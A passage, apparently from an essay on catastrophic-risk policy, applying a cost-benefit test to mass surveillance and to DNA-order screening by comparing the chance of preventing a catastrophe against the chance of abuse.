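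A policy can pass the test without being the best one available. Suppose narrow measures with almost no potential for abuse already prevent a fifth of the catastrophes in question, and adding surveillance would raise this to three fifths. Surveillance then contributes only the difference, 1% × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 per cent. If its chance of abuse is 0.25 per cent, it would pass the test on its own but fail as an addition to the narrow measures.

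Nobody can estimate the chance of abuse to within a tenth of a percentage point for an institution that has never existed, so the test can't settle whether to build a panopticon. It is more useful for small measures. If the chance of a black ball is much lower, at 0.1 per cent, and a screening system would stop only one catastrophe in ten, the limit on *a* is 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000, with *s* still at 0.5. Checks on DNA orders seem unlikely to lead to a catastrophic tyranny even that often, so the remaining costs to weigh are those of running the system. If the catastrophe would kill 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, reducing its probability by one in 20,000 saves 60,000 lives on average.
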